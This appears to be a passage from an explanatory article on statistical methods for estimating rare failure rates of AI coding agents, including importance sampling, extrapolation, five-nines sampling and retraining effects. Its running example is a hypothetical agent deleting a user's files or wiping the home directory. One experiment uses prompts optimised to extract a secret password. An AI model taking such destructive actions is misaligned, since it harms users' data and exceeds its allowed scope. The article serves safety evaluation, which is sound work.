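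The hundredfold reduction in the number of questions would be hard to achieve with a coding agent. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which a model's developer can calculate without generating any text. An agent can delete files in countless ways, so the developer would have to run each scenario many times. Running each of 1,000 scenarios 1,000 times would take a million runs, enough to count failures directly at quite low rates. Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling within scenarios and dropping scenarios that are clearly not among the most dangerous. Both would reduce the number of runs needed, but any errors in the estimates for individual scenarios would then affect the forecast.

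In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) worked out when these forecasts are too high or too low. With ten scores and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the forecasts tend to overstate the risk, which is the safer error. They also tend to be too high if dangerous scenarios thin out faster than the straight line implies. The tendency to overstate risk weakens if those scenarios thin out more slowly.

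A forecast can be much too low if the test misses a rare group of very dangerous scenarios. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a language model has to keep a password secret, and a few of the prompts are attacks optimised to extract it. For one password, the forecast chance of a leak from the worst prompt was about 35%, but the actual chance was 93%. The coding agent's home-directory scripts could cause the same error. They make up 0.1% of tasks, so a test of 500 tasks has a 61% chance of including none, while 100,000 tasks would include about 100. The danger of those scripts can't be estimated from the ten riskiest ordinary edits.

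Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning a model so that its failures follow the straight line. In their main experiments, this made forecasts much more accurate and reduced the worst failures. But they had to block any adjustment that would raise a scenario's risk, because otherwise training often made a model more predictable by making it worse. A more accurate forecast after retraining is therefore no evidence that the model is safer.

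### Measuring reliability on nearly perfect scores

"Five nines" is engineers' shorthand for 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) studies school mathematics problems that models almost always solve. It turns each problem into a template with interchangeable names and numbers, which gives about 100,000 versions. A few values often cause most of the failures. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

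Their method starts by choosing values at random. After each round, it becomes more likely to choose values that appeared in failures, and at the end it reweights the results to match the original mix. It also draws between 10% and 50% of the final sample from the original mix, so that no problem can have an extremely large weight. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, this gave an interval as narrow as random sampling would give with 156 times as many runs. The reduction in runs was usually much smaller, often between twofold and tenfold, and sometimes there was none.

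The method saves little when failures are spread evenly over the inputs. Kim and colleagues got their best results by running each problem up to 24 times and taking the majority answer, which removed most of the random errors and left the systematic ones. A coding agent's failures may be less concentrated, because an action such as deleting a user's files takes effect without a majority vote. Kim and colleagues also left out combinations of model and template with too few failures, and they describe the measured error rates as mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%, or three to four nines of reliability.

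To use this approach, the coding agent's developer would need a task generator with adjustable features, such as the type of request, the folder layout and whether a script changes HOME. The developer would also need to know how often each combination of these features occurs in use. The search could then find dangerous combinations nobody had thought of, but only among features the generator can vary.

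Sometimes no practical search can find a failing input. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code) of its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, yet the probability of that code is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. ARC therefore tried fitting a statistical distribution to a model's activations and extending it to values that no test had produced. One version splits each recorded activation into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so 1,000 recordings give a million artificial ones. This requires the parts to be independent, which they may not be. In experiments on models with one to four layers, this version did better than counting but worse than importance sampling.

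### Why a good estimate is not an upper bound

Three times a new ALE estimate can't be treated as a 95% upper confidence bound just because 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three. Even if the 41 had been a random sample of future uses, the true share of errors larger than a factor of three could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The sample wasn't random, since the estimates used one model and many shared a task.

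Reichherzer and colleagues give a formula that shows what is missing. If Δ is the distance from the measured blend to the target, and the slope of the log failure rate never changes by more than *C* per unit of *α*, the bend in the curve can change the estimate by a factor of up to

$$e^{C\Delta^2/2}$$

Over 5.5 units, the error can be as large as a factor of 4.5 if *C* is 0.1, and over 90 if *C* is 0.3. The tester can estimate the bend at the measured blend but not along the rest of the path, where failures are too rare to observe.

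Importance sampling has a similar gap. A tester could toss a coin before each run to choose between the agent and the less careful model, which guarantees that no failure has a weight above 2. After 3,000 runs, about 1,500 would come from the agent. If the agent has a kind of failure that neither model showed in those runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 500 on its rate. Using the agent for all 3,000 runs would have given a limit of 1 in 1,000. Any lower limit requires an assumption about unseen failures.

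Kim and colleagues checked their 99% intervals by drawing 100 separate samples and counting how many intervals contained the true rate. They report only the settings in which at least 98% of the intervals contained it. They knew the true rate because they had already generated answers to every version of each problem. A developer who doesn't know the true rate cannot make this check.

The scoring rule also affects which method looks best. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that importance sampling over inputs often finds no failures among the rarest events and returns an estimate of zero, for which some common scoring rules are undefined. Their new method usually beat ARC's recombination method when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but ARC's method could win when they penalised underestimates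 much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. The comparison that penalises underestimates more heavily is more relevant to a safety claim.

An estimate can still reduce the testing needed if it supports the prior belief used in conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose an estimate covers the whole operational profile and puts the failure rate at 1 in 100,000. If the method's record on comparable agents justifies 90% confidence that the estimate is at most ten times too low, the assessor can be 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. By the earlier calculation, 830 trials without a failure would then give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The developer would need that record first, and each entry in it requires a direct count of failures.

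### What to recalculate after retraining

None of these estimates carries over to a retrained version. The table lists the access each method needs and the parts the developer has to redo.

| Method | Access needed | What to redo after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over outputs | Token probabilities from both models, and internal access to create the less careful one | All the weights, plus new runs to look for new kinds of failure |
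| Copying promising partial outputs | Activations, and the ability to copy an unfinished task | Everything |
| Extrapolation between models, including ALE | Full next-token probabilities from two versions that divide text into the same tokens | The blends, the failure rates and the slope |
| Forecasts from the riskiest scenarios | A failure probability for each scenario | All the probabilities, then the fitted line |
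| Five-nines sampling | Ability to run the model, and a task generator with known frequencies | All the runs, and the search for dangerous values |

A company that builds its agent on another firm's model can often use only the last two, because it can't see full token probabilities or the model's internals. With ALE, the developer also can't reuse the old value of *α*, since one unit of *α* represents a different change for each round of training.

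Importance sampling lets the developer reuse saved outputs after retraining. If the less careful model is unchanged, its outputs are still valid samples, and the developer only has to calculate how probable each saved failure is under the new version, which takes much less computation than running the agent again. In the earlier example, if retraining makes wiping the home directory ten times less likely, each weight falls from 0.0001 to 0.00001 and the estimate falls to 1 in a million. But if the same retraining has made wildcard mistakes more common, the saved outputs will probably contain none of them, and the estimate will fall even though the true failure rate has risen.

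The developer must also keep the saved failures out of the training data. Training on them would make those exact outputs less likely than other failures of the same kind, so the new estimate would be too low.
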